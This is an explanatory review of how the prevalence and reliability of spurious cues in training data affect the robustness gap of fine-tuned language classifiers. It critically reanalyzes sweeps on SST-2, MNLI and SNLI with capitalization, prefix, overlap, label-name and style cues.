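# How shortcut prevalence in training data widens the gap between shortcut-aligned and shortcut-free accuracy in fine-tuned language classifiers

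## What is varied and what is measured

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a machine-learning model comes to rely on a superficial feature that happens to go with the right answer in its training data. The model then loses accuracy on examples where the feature is missing or is paired with a different answer. In text classification, the feature can be a word such as "not", an actor's name, a run of capital letters or a prefix like "Speaker 1:". Researchers have known since at least 2018 that language models learn shortcuts. It is less clear how many training examples must contain the feature before accuracy suffers, and whether accuracy then falls gradually or suddenly.

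### Fine-tuning and two standard tasks

A language model is a network first trained on a large body of general text. To turn it into a classifier, an engineer adds a small output layer that produces a score for each label, then fine-tunes the model by continuing the training on a much smaller set of labelled texts. In the usual arrangement for BERT, a language model from Google, the network condenses the input into one vector, a linear layer turns that vector into a score, and training adjusts every weight in both the network and the new layer (Niven and Kao, 2019, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*). Training aims to lower the average error on the labels, regardless of whether the rule that lowers it does so for a good or a bad reason.

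Two tasks recur in this research. The first, SST-2, is to classify a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and is one of the nine tasks in the benchmark collection *GLUE* (2018). Its sentences come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. According to *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019), the treebank contains 11,855 one-sentence reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, graded on a five-step scale that SST-2 reduces to two.

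The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) showed crowdworkers a sentence (the premise) and asked them to write one hypothesis that must be true if the premise is (entailment), one that must be false (contradiction) and one that could be either (neutral). The corpus has 433,000 pairs. For example, the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" is paired with the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", which is labeled neutral.

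*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) explains that a worker in a hurry can write a contradiction by negating the premise, so "not" became associated with the contradiction label. Entailed hypotheses tend to reuse the premise's words, but shared words don't guarantee entailment. For example, "The man hit a dog" does not entail "The dog hit a man". Negation and word overlap are cues, which are superficial features that correlate with the label in the training data but don't define it. A shortcut is a rule that predicts the label from a cue alone, such as "negation, therefore contradiction".

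A cue does not always become a shortcut. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), whose experiments use vision models, distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, or how easily a model can extract and use it. It cites earlier cases in which networks relied more on the less predictive of two features. Two cues with identical statistics may therefore harm a model to different degrees.

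### Prevalence and reliability

Describing the statistics of a single cue takes two numbers, which Niven and Kao call coverage and productivity. They studied a task where a classifier must pick, from two candidate assumptions, the one that connects a reason to a claim. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people, but BERT still reached 71% when given only the two assumptions. Much of the signal came from single words, above all "not". A classifier could simply choose the assumption that contained "not". This rule applied to 64% of the data (its coverage) and gave the right answer in 61% of those cases (its productivity).

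Per 1,000 items, that makes about 390 in which "not" points to the right answer, 250 in which it points to the wrong one, and 360 in which it points to neither. Prevalence is the fraction of all training examples in which the cue agrees with the label, here 39%. Reliability is the same fraction among only the examples that carry the cue, here 61%. An unmarked example is one without the cue, and a counterexample is one whose cue points to the wrong label.

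In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) separately varied how often a shortcut appeared in the training data and how reliably it predicted the label. They inserted actors' names into film reviews, one name for each sentiment, and fine-tuned GPT-2. Even when a perfectly reliable name appeared in only 1% of the training reviews, the classifier misclassified every test review where the name pointed to the opposite sentiment. At a frequency of 0.1% and a reliability of 80%, such names still lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

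Other experimental settings are harder to interpret. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, inserted the word "honestly" into Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% for one to five stars, and multiplied all five probabilities by a "strength" λ. If the five ratings are equally common, lowering λ from 1.0 to 0.6 cuts the share of reviews with the word from 50% to 30%, but five-star reviews make up 40% of the reviews with the word in both cases, so its presence is as informative as before. Its absence becomes less informative, because a review without "honestly" never has five stars at λ = 1.0, while about 11% of such reviews do at 0.6.

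### One ratio, three training sets

Published experiments often report a single "shortcut ratio" or "cheating rate", but the same ratio can describe different training sets. With 1,000 training texts and a ratio of 0.9, three schemes in use each produce a different set.

| What happens to the other tenth | Agreeing cue | Unmarked | Counterexamples | Prevalence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
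| Left unmarked | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Given a wrong cue | 900 | 0 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| Given a random cue (three labels) | 933 | 0 | 67 | 93% | 93% |

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) sweeps the prevalence of three cues and provides the most direct evidence on its effect. It uses the term "shortcut ratio" for two different designs. The remaining examples carry no cue on SST-2, but on MNLI they are counterexamples, in which the cue points to a wrong label. He et al. give every example a cue that encodes the true label with probability *p* and a random label otherwise. Because a random label is sometimes correct, the cue matches the true label in a share *p* + (1 − *p*)/*K* of examples, where *K* is the number of labels. For *p* = 0.9, that is 93.3% with three labels and 95% with two. *Learning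 from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf et al., 2020) reuses the experiment and its symbol but draws the label for the remaining examples from the two wrong ones. At *p* = 0.9 with three labels, He et al. therefore have 67 counterexamples per thousand, while Sanh, Wolf et al. have 100.

The schemes also differ at the left end of the axis, where the ratio is 0. The unmarked scheme produces ordinary data, the random scheme produces a cue that carries no information, and the wrong-cue scheme produces a cue that is always wrong. With two labels, an always-wrong cue identifies the label perfectly. The wrong-cue scheme's cue carries no information at a ratio of 50% with two labels, or one third with three.

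The schemes also differ in whether training penalizes reliance on the cue. If the remainder is unmarked, a classifier can follow the cue wherever it occurs, use the text elsewhere, and get all 1,000 examples right. A counterexample penalizes reliance on the cue because the classifier can fit that example only by giving the text more weight than the cue or by memorizing the text.

### Three test sets and the robustness gap

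Accuracy after such training depends on how the cue relates to the label in the test set. In a shortcut-aligned test set, the cue always agrees with the label, and papers often call accuracy on this set in-distribution (ID) accuracy. In a shortcut-free test set, the cue is absent or unrelated to the label, and "OOD" (out-of-distribution) or "clean" accuracy usually means accuracy on this kind of set. In a conflicting test set, the cue always points to the wrong label. The robustness gap is shortcut-aligned accuracy minus shortcut-free accuracy, in percentage points.

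Four idealized classifiers show why "absent" and "unrelated" are not interchangeable. In this example, the two labels are equally common, and the text alone allows 90% accuracy. The weighted mix in the last row adds the evidence from the cue and the text. In 60% of texts, the wording leads to the correct prediction regardless of the cue. In the other 40%, the cue determines the prediction if it is present.

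| Classifier | Aligned | Shortcut-free, cue absent | Shortcut-free, cue random | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Shortcut only | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Cue if present, text otherwise | 100 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Weighted mix | 100 | 90 | 80 | 60 |

If the shortcut-free test omits the cue, a classifier that follows the cue whenever it is present has a gap of only 10 points, yet it gets every item wrong on the conflicting test. The weighted mix has the same gap but gets 60% of the conflicting items right. So a small gap on a test without the cue does not prove that the classifier ignores the cue. A test that assigns the cue at random reveals the reliance, because the cue then conflicts with the label on half of the items. Singh's shortcut-free test on SST-2 omits the cue, whereas the MNLI test balances it, so the two gaps do not measure quite the same thing.

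Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, derive the weighted mix of cue and text from Bayes' rule. If the cue and text are independent given the label, and the labels are equally common, the probability of a label is proportional to the product of the probabilities that the cue and the text each give it alone. With two labels and a cue that is right 90% of the time, a classifier should go against the cue only when the text favours the other label by more than 9 to 1. At 99% reliability, the threshold is 99 to 1. This is the best policy for data like the training data, and it follows the cue more often as the cue becomes more reliable.

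Real classifiers fall between the rows. In the actor experiment, with names inserted in about 0.3% of the training reviews, average accuracy over the two sentiments was 92% when the test name agreed with the label, 77% with the original names and 44% when the name conflicted. The robustness gap is 15 points, and the difference between aligned and conflicting accuracy is 48 points. Some papers report the aligned-to-conflicting difference as their main result. Zhou and colleagues, for example, report that BERT's accuracy on a four-way emotion task was 91.4% with "honestly" inserted as in training and 20.3% with the pattern reversed. That 71-point difference is not comparable to a robustness gap.

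The gap can also widen because shortcut-aligned accuracy rises. Clark and colleagues trained a recurrent network (not a fine-tuned language model) on MNLI with a token that indicated the correct label 80% of the time. It scored 86.5% on a test with the same pattern and 69.4% with random tokens, while a network trained on random tokens scored 78.9%. Compared with that second network, training with the shortcut raised shortcut-aligned accuracy by nearly 8 points and lowered shortcut-free accuracy by less than 10, which together make up the 17-point gap. When a paper emphasizes only the gap, it is worth looking for the shortcut-free accuracy as well.

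Some cues can't be removed from a test set because their absence also predicts a label. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of restaurant reviews filtered so that every positive review mentions ambiance and no negative one does, with 4,279 counterexamples kept for testing. In the filtered set, not mentioning ambiance predicts the negative label. The test set for such a cue must therefore be either balanced, so that the cue doesn't predict the label, or conflicting, so that it predicts the wrong one.

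### Smooth, abrupt and the horizontal axis

"Abrupt" can mean that accuracy holds steady up to some threshold and collapses just beyond it, or only that accuracy falls along a smooth curve, faster with each added percentage point of shortcut prevalence. Sweeps rarely have enough points to tell these apart. Singh's main plots use ratios of 50, 80, 90, 95 and 99%, so a large fall between the last two could be a sudden drop at 98% or a steady decline across the interval. Averaging over training runs makes the distinction harder still, because if each run either collapses or does not, the mean can decline gradually even though no individual run does. Niven and Kao saw a similar effect when 5 of 20 BERT runs failed to train at all and pulled the mean down to 67%, against a median of 71%.

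The choice of horizontal axis alone can make shortcut-free accuracy appear to drop suddenly. This can happen, for example, if the remaining training examples are unmarked and each halving of their number lowers shortcut-free accuracy by exactly 5 points.

| Texts with the cue | Unmarked texts in 1,000 | Shortcut-free accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 92.0% |
| 80% | 200 | 85.4% |
| 90% | 100 | 80.4% |
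| 95% | 50 | 75.4% |
| 99% | 10 | 63.8% |

These values form a straight line when plotted against the number of unmarked texts on a logarithmic scale. When they are plotted against the percentage of texts with the cue, the decline steepens from about 0.2 points of accuracy per percentage point between 50 and 80% to 2.9 between 95 and 99%. The step from 95 to 99% is only four percentage points, but it removes four fifths of the remaining unmarked texts.

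Percentages also don't show the size of the training set. At a 99% ratio for capitalization, Singh reports that Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, had a shortcut-free accuracy of 49.0% in the sweep and 69.6% in a separate comparison. The sweep apparently used 2,000 training texts, of which 20 would be unmarked, and the comparison used 10,000, of which 100 would be unmarked. Other differences between the two experiments may contribute, but the ratio alone does not determine accuracy.

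One solution is to vary the two counts independently. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) does so for a stock phrase that the language model Tülu 3 attaches to its answers to some mathematics questions, using a grid of training sets that vary the number of examples with the phrase and the number without it. The frequency of the phrase in the model's output changed with both counts. He et al. use a different control: they remove the examples with a deliberately correct cue and train on the rest. Although the cue no longer predicts the label, accuracy still falls at high cheating rates because too few examples remain to learn the task from. A shortage of useful data may therefore cause part of the decline in any such sweep.

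## The direct sweep of capitalization, speaker prefixes and word overlap

Singh presented the sweep at the ACL Student Research Workshop in July 2026. The study fine-tunes Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B to test three cues: capitalization and a speaker prefix in SST-2, and word overlap in MNLI. For capitalization, the robustness gap is moderate when 90% of the training examples contain the cue, barely larger at 95%, and two to three times as large at 99%.

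### How the cues enter the training data

For the capitalization cue, Singh puts positive sentences in lower case and negative ones in capitals. The ratio sets how many training sentences are changed this way, and the rest are left alone. For the speaker cue, a prefix such as "Speaker 1:" before the sentence indicates its label. Neither cue changes the words in the sentence itself.

Word overlap already occurs in MNLI, so it does not have to be inserted. A pair agrees with the cue if it has high overlap and is labelled entailment, or has low overlap and is labelled something else. All other pairs are counterexamples, so the ratio on MNLI is both the prevalence and the reliability of the cue. On SST-2, Singh varies only the prevalence, at least by design.

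Training lasts three epochs, or passes through the training set, and each weight update uses 64 examples, so there are about 94 updates with 2,000 training examples and about 470 with 10,000. Singh does not say explicitly which size the sweep used. The comparison of training remedies used 10,000, and the sweep's results differ from that comparison's, so the sweep most likely used 2,000. A training set of 2,000 has 200 unmarked examples at a ratio of 90%, 100 at 95% and 20 at 99%.

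Some of those unmarked examples may be very short. Hugging Face's page for *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2* lists 67,349 training items, but the treebank has only 11,855 sentences. Most of the items must therefore be phrases cut from sentences, such as "rich and sudden wisdom" in the copy of GLUE on Hugging Face. The 872 validation items appear to be whole sentences, because Potts (2022), in a notebook for a Stanford course, counts 444 positive and 428 negative sentences in the treebank's development set, which also total 872. If Singh sampled from the usual training split, many of the 20 unmarked examples at 99% would be fragments of a few words.

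### Accuracy as capitalization spreads

Singh reports shortcut-free accuracy at both ends of the capitalization sweep and the gap at three ratios. The "at most" entries in the table follow from the gaps, since shortcut-aligned accuracy can't exceed 100%.

| Ratio | Unmarked texts in 2,000 | Llama, shortcut-free | Llama, gap | Gemma, shortcut-free | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 93.2 | not stated | 91.8 | not stated |
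| 90% | 200 | at most 85.6 | 14.4 | at most 82.6 | 17.4 |
| 95% | 100 | at most 82.2 | 17.8 | at most 81.0 | 19.0 |
| 99% | 20 | 49.0 | about 51 | 60.2 | about 39 |

At a ratio of 90%, Llama has already lost at least 7.6 points of shortcut-free accuracy and Gemma at least 9.2. Raising the ratio to 95% widens the gap by 3.4 points for Llama and 1.6 for Gemma, and raising it from 95% to 99% adds about 33 and 20 more. Singh describes the rise in the gap as sharp, but for capitalization this is true mainly of that last step.

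Part of that steepness comes from the horizontal axis, and counting in halvings of the unmarked texts corrects for this. Going from 200 to 100 unmarked texts is one halving, and going from 100 to 20 is about 2.3. Llama's gap grows by 3.4 points in the first halving and by about 14 points per halving after that, while Gemma's grows by 1.6 and then about 9. Growth per halving therefore speeds up only four- to fivefold, compared with 12-fold for Llama and 16-fold for Gemma when measured per percentage point of prevalence. The logarithmic scale removes much of the bend but not all of it, so a constant increase per halving doesn't fully explain the growth between 100 and 20 unmarked texts.

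It is still unclear whether accuracy falls gradually or abruptly between 95% and 99%. Singh's appendix plots mark 97% on the horizontal axis, which suggests a further run at that ratio, and Llama's gap there would help to settle the question. If the slow growth before 95% continued up to a threshold at 98%, the gap at 97% would be about 19 points. If the gap instead grew between 95% and 99% by a constant amount each time the share of examples that don't follow the shortcut halved, it would be about 28 points at 97%. Growth in a straight line over the same range would put it at about 34. Llama's accuracy at 99% is also close to the 50% expected from guessing. It may have reached that floor earlier, in which case the real decline was steeper than the results at 95% and 99% suggest.

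The flat stretch between 90 and 95% is not well established either. Even on all 872 validation sentences, Gemma's 1.6-point increase would amount to only 14 sentences, and another run could easily erase or double it. Singh's appendix shows curves for three more random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples), but it is unclear whether these are real results. The caption calls them additional runs, while the heading on the plots is "Illustrative seed-variation envelopes" and the legend distinguishes an "observed" curve from "illustrative seed variants". Each point in the sweep is therefore best treated as one run. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the jump at 99%, which is large and appears in both models, but it could explain the finer shape of the curve.

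### The speaker prefix and word overlap at 99%

The most complete figures for the other two cues come from the 10,000-example comparison at a ratio of 99%. The table shows the results for ordinary fine-tuning. We get shortcut-aligned accuracy by adding the gap Singh reports to the shortcut-free accuracy.

| Cue | Model | Aligned | Shortcut-free | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | Llama | 99.8 | 69.6 | 30.2 |
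| Capitalization | Gemma | 98.6 | 61.2 | 37.4 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 100.0 | 86.0 | 14.0 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 99.7 | 88.2 | 11.5 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 95.2 | 80.2 | 15.0 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 94.3 | 81.3 | 13.0 |

The speaker prefix lowers shortcut-free accuracy much less than capitalization does, and a good part of its gap comes from higher accuracy on the aligned test. Trained without any cue, the sweep's classifiers reached 93.2% (Llama) and 91.8% (Gemma). Relative to these baselines, Llama's 14-point prefix gap consists of a 6.8-point gain on the aligned test and a 7.2-point loss on the shortcut-free test. Gemma's consists of a 7.9-point gain and a 3.6-point loss. Llama's capitalization gap consists of a 6.6-point gain and a 23.6-point loss. These splits are approximate, because a classifier trained on 10,000 ordinary examples would probably reach a somewhat higher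 baseline accuracy, which would make the losses larger.

The prefix was probably more damaging in the smaller sweep, at least to Llama. Each panel of Singh's plot has its own accuracy scale, and the lowest mark is 70% for Llama and 85% for Gemma. Llama's shortcut-free accuracy therefore seems to have ended near 70%, a gap of about 30 points. That would be well above its 17.8-point gap for capitalization at 95%, so the prefix is "milder" only when compared with capitalization at the same ratio.

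Singh treats the prefix as a negative control, a case of "harmless availability" in which the network represents the cue clearly but the cue does not interfere with the task, partly because CDRE stays low for the prefix. CDRE measures how closely the network's internal directions for cue and label align. But the shortcut-free test omits the prefix, so it shows only that the prefix is harmless when it disappears after training, and it can't expose a classifier that follows the prefix whenever it is present. Both classifiers do use the prefix heavily, since their aligned accuracy is 99.7 to 100% where the text alone supports 92 or 93%. Measuring how often the prefix overrides the text would require a test set in which the two conflict, which Singh did not use. In the actor-name experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues, conflicting names reduced accuracy far more than neutral ones, so such a test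 could show that the prefix is considerably more harmful than Singh's results suggest.

Word overlap produces gaps about as large as the prefix does, but aligned accuracy follows a different pattern, staying at 94 to 95%. A classifier that followed overlap alone would get every aligned pair right, so neither classifier has reduced the task to counting shared words. Singh also reports that Gemma reached 93.7% aligned and 82.3% balanced accuracy at 99% prevalence in the MNLI sweep, a gap of 11.4 points. The plot of the same sweep shows a label of 14 points, which may refer to the last point on its axis, at 100%.

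### Five times as much data at the same ratio

The two training sizes allow a rough test of whether the ratio or the number of unmarked examples matters more. A set of 2,000 at a ratio of 95% and a set of 10,000 at a ratio of 99% both contain 100 unmarked texts. For capitalization the results are:

| Training set | Texts with the cue | Unmarked | Llama, gap | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at 95% | 1,900 | 100 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
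| 10,000 at 99% | 9,900 | 100 | 30.2 | 37.4 |
| 2,000 at 99% | 1,980 | 20 | about 51 | about 39 |

The top two rows have the same number of unmarked texts, but the gap is 12 points larger for Llama and 18 points larger for Gemma in the row where more texts carry the cue. The bottom two rows have the same ratio of marked to unmarked texts but differ in size. Gemma's gap is nearly the same in both, and its shortcut-free accuracy rises only from 60.2 to 61.2% with the larger set. Llama's shortcut-free accuracy rises by more than 20 points. Llama's gap therefore depends on both the ratio and the number of unmarked texts, while Gemma's depends almost entirely on the ratio.

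The comparison confounds the number of texts with the number of updates, because three epochs on the larger set involve five times as many updates. After 94 updates on the 2,000 texts, Llama may have learned the capitalization pattern but not yet adjusted to the few texts that lack it, in which case longer training alone would have raised its accuracy. Longer training could also lower accuracy by reinforcing the cue. Fine-tuning on the 2,000 texts for 15 epochs would match the number of updates on the larger set and show which effect occurs.

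Failure to fit the training data does not seem to be the main problem at the larger size. Just Train Twice is a remedy that gives extra weight to examples that an initial classifier gets wrong. In its first stage, Llama misclassified only 7 of the 10,000 capitalization examples, so it classified at least 93 of the 100 unmarked texts correctly. Yet ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data leaves about 30% of clean test sentences misclassified. Llama evidently fit the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new sentences, as one would expect if it had partly memorized them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the first-stage classifier may differ somewhat from the one in the table.

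Two models of the same size thus respond very differently when the same data grow fivefold. These results are a poor basis for predicting how a model with ten or a hundred times as many parameters would behave, and Singh tested no models that large.

### Lower-case text in the capitalization test

The capitalization results depend on whether ordinary SST-2 text is free of the cue. Powalski and Stanisławek (2020), in *UniCase*, a study of how language models handle letter case, note that SST is the only GLUE task with lowercase text. The sample sentence on the SST-2 page reads "hide new secretions from the parental units", and a training row in the GLUE copy reads "it 's robert duvall !", with no capitals even for the actor's name. Hugging Face's loading script for SST-2 downloads the text from the GLUE archive, so both copies have the same origin. Potts prints sentences from the original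 treebank with their capitals intact, so the lower case comes from the GLUE version and not from the reviews.

The supposedly clean test may not be free of the shortcut, though this is an inference from the design that Singh did not test. If Singh used the common lower-case version, an unmarked positive sentence looks exactly like a positive sentence with the cue. An unmarked negative sentence is also in lower case, which marks positives in this training set, so it acts as a counterexample. The test is then half aligned and half conflicting. Even with the original capitals, an unmarked sentence would look much more like the lower-case positives than like the negatives in full capitals.

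If Singh used the same set of sentences in both tests, the positive sentences are identical in each. With equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, and the cue spread evenly over both, the whole gap at 2,000 training texts must then come from the negative half, where it is twice as large as the overall gap.

| Ratio | Lower-case negatives in training | Odds that a lower-case text is positive | Llama, gap on negatives | Gemma, gap on negatives |
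|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10 to 1 | 29 | 35 |
| 95% | 50 | 20 to 1 | 36 | 38 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 to 1 | about 100 | about 78 |

At a ratio of 99%, the training set would contain ten negative texts in lower case, some perhaps only three or four words long. By Bayes' rule, a classifier should call a lower-case sentence negative only if its wording favours that label by more than 100 to 1. Few one-sentence reviews are so plainly negative, so we would expect a classifier that fits such data well to lose much accuracy at 99%.

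The published figures can partly test this inference. If Llama labeled every lower-case sentence positive, its shortcut-free accuracy would equal the share of positive sentences in the test. In the full validation set that share is 444 of 872, or 50.9%. Llama scored 49.0%, which is slightly too low for the full set but quite possible for a sample of a few hundred sentences. Guessing, or labeling everything negative, would also give an accuracy near 50%, but accuracy by label would distinguish these explanations. If the inference is right, both models would score nearly 100% on the positive sentences of a balanced test, while on the negative ones Llama would score about zero and Gemma about 20%.

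Capital letters may also hurt accuracy by changing how a tokenizer splits words into the pieces a language model processes. Powalski and Stanisławek show that the tokenizer in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, keeps "acknowledgement" whole but cuts "ACKNOWLEDGEMENT" into six pieces. They also trained their own RoBERTa model, and its median accuracy on SST over four runs was 94.0% with the text as distributed and 89.1% with all training and test text in capitals. They suspect that the drop comes from the heavy fragmentation and the scarcity of capitals in the text on which language models first train.

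Llama and Gemma have their own tokenizers. If these, like RoBERTa's, encode "dull" and "DULL" as different tokens, then at a 99% ratio the classifiers learn about negative wording almost entirely from capitalized tokens. The test uses the lower-case ones, so some of the lost accuracy would reflect vocabulary that training hardly covered rather than reliance on the capitalization cue.

The speaker prefix has neither problem. A sentence without a prefix carries no evidence for either label, and adding one leaves its words unchanged. The contrast between capitalization and the prefix may therefore come from these differences in design rather than from how a network represents the two cues. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of shortcut-free test for both, with capitals assigned at random in both halves of the test set and random prefixes added to the sentences.

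### The reversed correlation at the left end of MNLI

On MNLI, a ratio of 0% reverses the cue, so high overlap always goes with non-entailment and low overlap with entailment. Because the cue separates two classes, it is neutral at 50%, and a curve showing the growth of the usual shortcut should start there.

Singh reports a negative gap of 17.1 points on MNLI at 0%, meaning that accuracy was higher on the balanced test than on the aligned one. Training at that ratio rewards a classifier for linking high overlap to non-entailment, so it should do badly where high overlap means entailment, which is enough to explain the result. The negative gap suggests that the classifier learned the opposite shortcut, and is not evidence that it was especially robust.

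The balanced test also lets us estimate accuracy on pairs that conflict with the cue, which Singh did not measure. If half of the balanced pairs agree with the cue and half conflict with it, and the agreeing half is as hard as the aligned test, balanced accuracy is the average of aligned and conflicting accuracy. For the classifiers trained on 10,000 pairs at a ratio of 99%, conflicting accuracy would then be about 65% for Llama and 68% for Gemma. These figures are about 30 and 26 points below aligned accuracy, which is twice the gap between aligned and balanced accuracy. At a ratio of 0%, conflicting accuracy would be about 34 points above aligned accuracy. The effects at the two ends of the range are roughly symmetric, as they should be if 50% is the neutral point.

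These estimates also show how small the MNLI gaps are. Both classifiers would still get about two thirds of the conflicting pairs right after training on data in which overlap pointed to the correct label 99 times out of 100. If the lower-case inference holds, Llama in the capitalization sweep got almost none of its conflicting sentences right at the same ratio.

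## Other sweeps with inserted cues

Singh's capitalization results suggest that most of the accuracy loss occurs when nearly every training text carries the cue. Since 2019, other researchers have inserted cues into training text and raised the cues' strength in steps, usually with counterexamples among the remaining examples. In two of these sweeps, accuracy starts to fall much earlier, at a cue reliability of roughly 60 to 75%. Part of the difference comes from how each study tests its classifiers.

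### The label in front of the hypothesis

He et al. used SNLI, a corpus of 549,367 training pairs in the same format as MNLI but based on image captions. They put a label name and the word "and" in front of each hypothesis (for example, "contradiction and"). In training, the name was set to the correct label with probability *p*, the cheating rate, and chosen at random otherwise. In the test set, it was always random. They trained BERT and two older networks: a decomposable attention model, which ignores word order, and ESIM, which processes each sentence with recurrent layers.

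All three models stayed fairly accurate when the cue was mild. Accuracy fell significantly once *p* passed 0.6, and at 0.9 it was about 20% below that of the same model trained without the cue. BERT's accuracy fell slightly less than that of the other two. At *p* = 1, where the name indicates the correct label in every training example, all three models scored about 33% on the test, which is chance accuracy with three labels.

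BERT scores 90.8% on SNLI without the cue. If the 20% loss means percentage points, BERT lost little accuracy up to 0.6, roughly 20 points between 0.6 and 0.9, and nearly 40 more between 0.9 and 1.0. This curve is therefore also steepest at the right-hand end, although the decline begins well before that.

At a rate of 0.6, the name agrees with the label in 73% of the training pairs once chance matches are counted, so the cue is stronger than the rate implies. Given a name, its own label is 5.5 times as likely as each alternative, and 28 times as likely at *p* = 0.9.

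The random test also understates the effect, because a third of the names in it are correct and a classifier that has learned the cue does very well on those pairs. If BERT got nearly all of them right and scored 71% overall, its accuracy on the pairs with a wrong name was only about 56%.

### Harm from the cue and harm from too little data

He and colleagues trained a control model on only the examples with a random label name. This control separates the harm of following the cue from the harm of having fewer useful examples. At *p* = 0.9, it had about 55,000 training pairs.

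The control clearly outperformed ordinary training. The distance between the two curves at a given *p* measures the harm from learning the cue, and the control's decline at high cheating rates measures the harm from having less data.

The same data could support higher accuracy than the control reaches, because the 90% of pairs left out of its training are still genuine pairs with correct labels. Someone who knew about the cue could delete the inserted words and train on everything. He and colleagues present the control as the best case for their remedy, which gives little or no weight to examples that a biased model already predicts well.

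The control also depends on which examples count as "the rest". The paper's general recipe discards every example that a biased classifier gets right. If that classifier saw only the name, the recipe would also discard the examples whose name is right by chance, and every remaining name would be wrong. A model trained on those remaining examples could learn to rule out the named label, and would then lose accuracy on the third of test pairs where the name is right. He and colleagues describe the cue as useless for predicting the remaining examples, so they probably kept the chance matches.

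### How a classifier can score 0%

Sanh and colleagues ran the experiment on a much smaller training set, the first 20,000 examples of MNLI. Their cue was a digit before the hypothesis: 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. They fine-tuned BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, and TinyBERT, a two-layer model with 4 million. TinyBERT's accuracy fell quickly as the cheating rate rose, reaching 0% at a rate of 0.9. BERT-base's accuracy held up longer and began to fall markedly at a rate of about 0.6.

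TinyBERT's score of 0% is far below the 33% expected from guessing, so Sanh and colleagues' description of the test-set digit as random and uninformative cannot be quite right. If the digit were random among the three labels, a classifier that always followed it would be correct a third of the time. To get every item wrong, TinyBERT would have had to predict a different label whenever the digit was correct, even though training had led it to follow the digit.

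The score makes sense if the test digit was always wrong. Non-matching digits in training come only from the two incorrect labels, so the same recipe with *p* set to 0 would produce a test set in which every digit is randomly chosen from the two wrong answers. This is an inference from the score, since the paper does not describe the test set that way, but it is hard to see how else a classifier could reach zero.

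If the inference is right, TinyBERT at 0% is no worse than a classifier that scores 33% on the test used by He and colleagues, because both follow the cue. Accuracy at the left end of the curve may also be too high to serve as a baseline, since a classifier trained with an always-wrong digit can learn to eliminate one label and do the same on the test. Even a model that could not read the sentences would get 50% this way.

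### Writing style as the cue

Few real datasets contain cues as obvious as an inserted label name or digit. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) used writing style as the cue instead. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite SST-2 sentences as Gen-Z slang or Shakespearean English while preserving the sentiment. The Shakespearean version of "An edgy thriller that delivers a surprising punch" includes the phrase "A tale most daring".

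In the training data, Kasa and colleagues gave positive sentences the slang style and negative sentences the Shakespearean style in 50% to 90% of cases. The remaining sentences had the opposite style and served as counterexamples, so there were 100 counterexamples in every 1,000 sentences at the 90% level. At test time the styles were random, and the paper reports worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and style.

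At 90/10, BERT's worst-group accuracy was about 27% and that of a GPT-2 classifier of a different type was close to zero, although both had an overall accuracy of about 90%. Worst-group accuracy here is in effect accuracy on the harder half of a conflicting test set, so it should be lower than accuracy on a test set with random cues.

The overall accuracy of 90% and the group accuracy of 27% can hardly come from the same test set. If styles are random and positive and negative sentences are about equally common, each group makes up a quarter of the test set, so a classifier with 27% accuracy in one group could score at most 82% overall, and one with zero at most 75%. The 90% would fit a test set with the same 90/10 pattern as the training data. On such a test set, a classifier that used only style would score exactly 90% overall and zero in both conflicting groups, which is very close to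 GPT-2's results.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) studies a training method under controlled shifts in such cues. It warns more generally that pooled out-of-distribution accuracy can hide reliance on a shortcut, and recommends reporting accuracy by class and intervening on the cue directly.

Kasa and colleagues used one random seed for their text experiments, so small differences between models in the style results mean little. They argue that weakness in one style would hurt both sentiments equally and so could not make accuracy collapse in a single group. This argument is mostly convincing, because a classifier that guessed on Shakespearean sentences would score about 50% on them, not zero.

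### Generative and discriminative classifiers

The GPT-2 model in that experiment is a generative classifier. It estimates the probability of the text given each label and picks the label under which the text is more likely, whereas a discriminative classifier such as BERT estimates the probability of each label given the text. Kasa and colleagues put the label before the sentence and train GPT-2 to predict the whole sequence. At test time, they score the sentence once with each label in front.

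On the rewritten SST-2, GPT-2, the generative classifier, relied on the shortcut more than BERT did, and the difference in their worst-group accuracy grew at every step from 50/50 to 90/10. Earlier work, mostly on images, had suggested that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. The two models also differ in architecture, size and pretraining, so this comparison alone does not show that the generative approach caused the difference.

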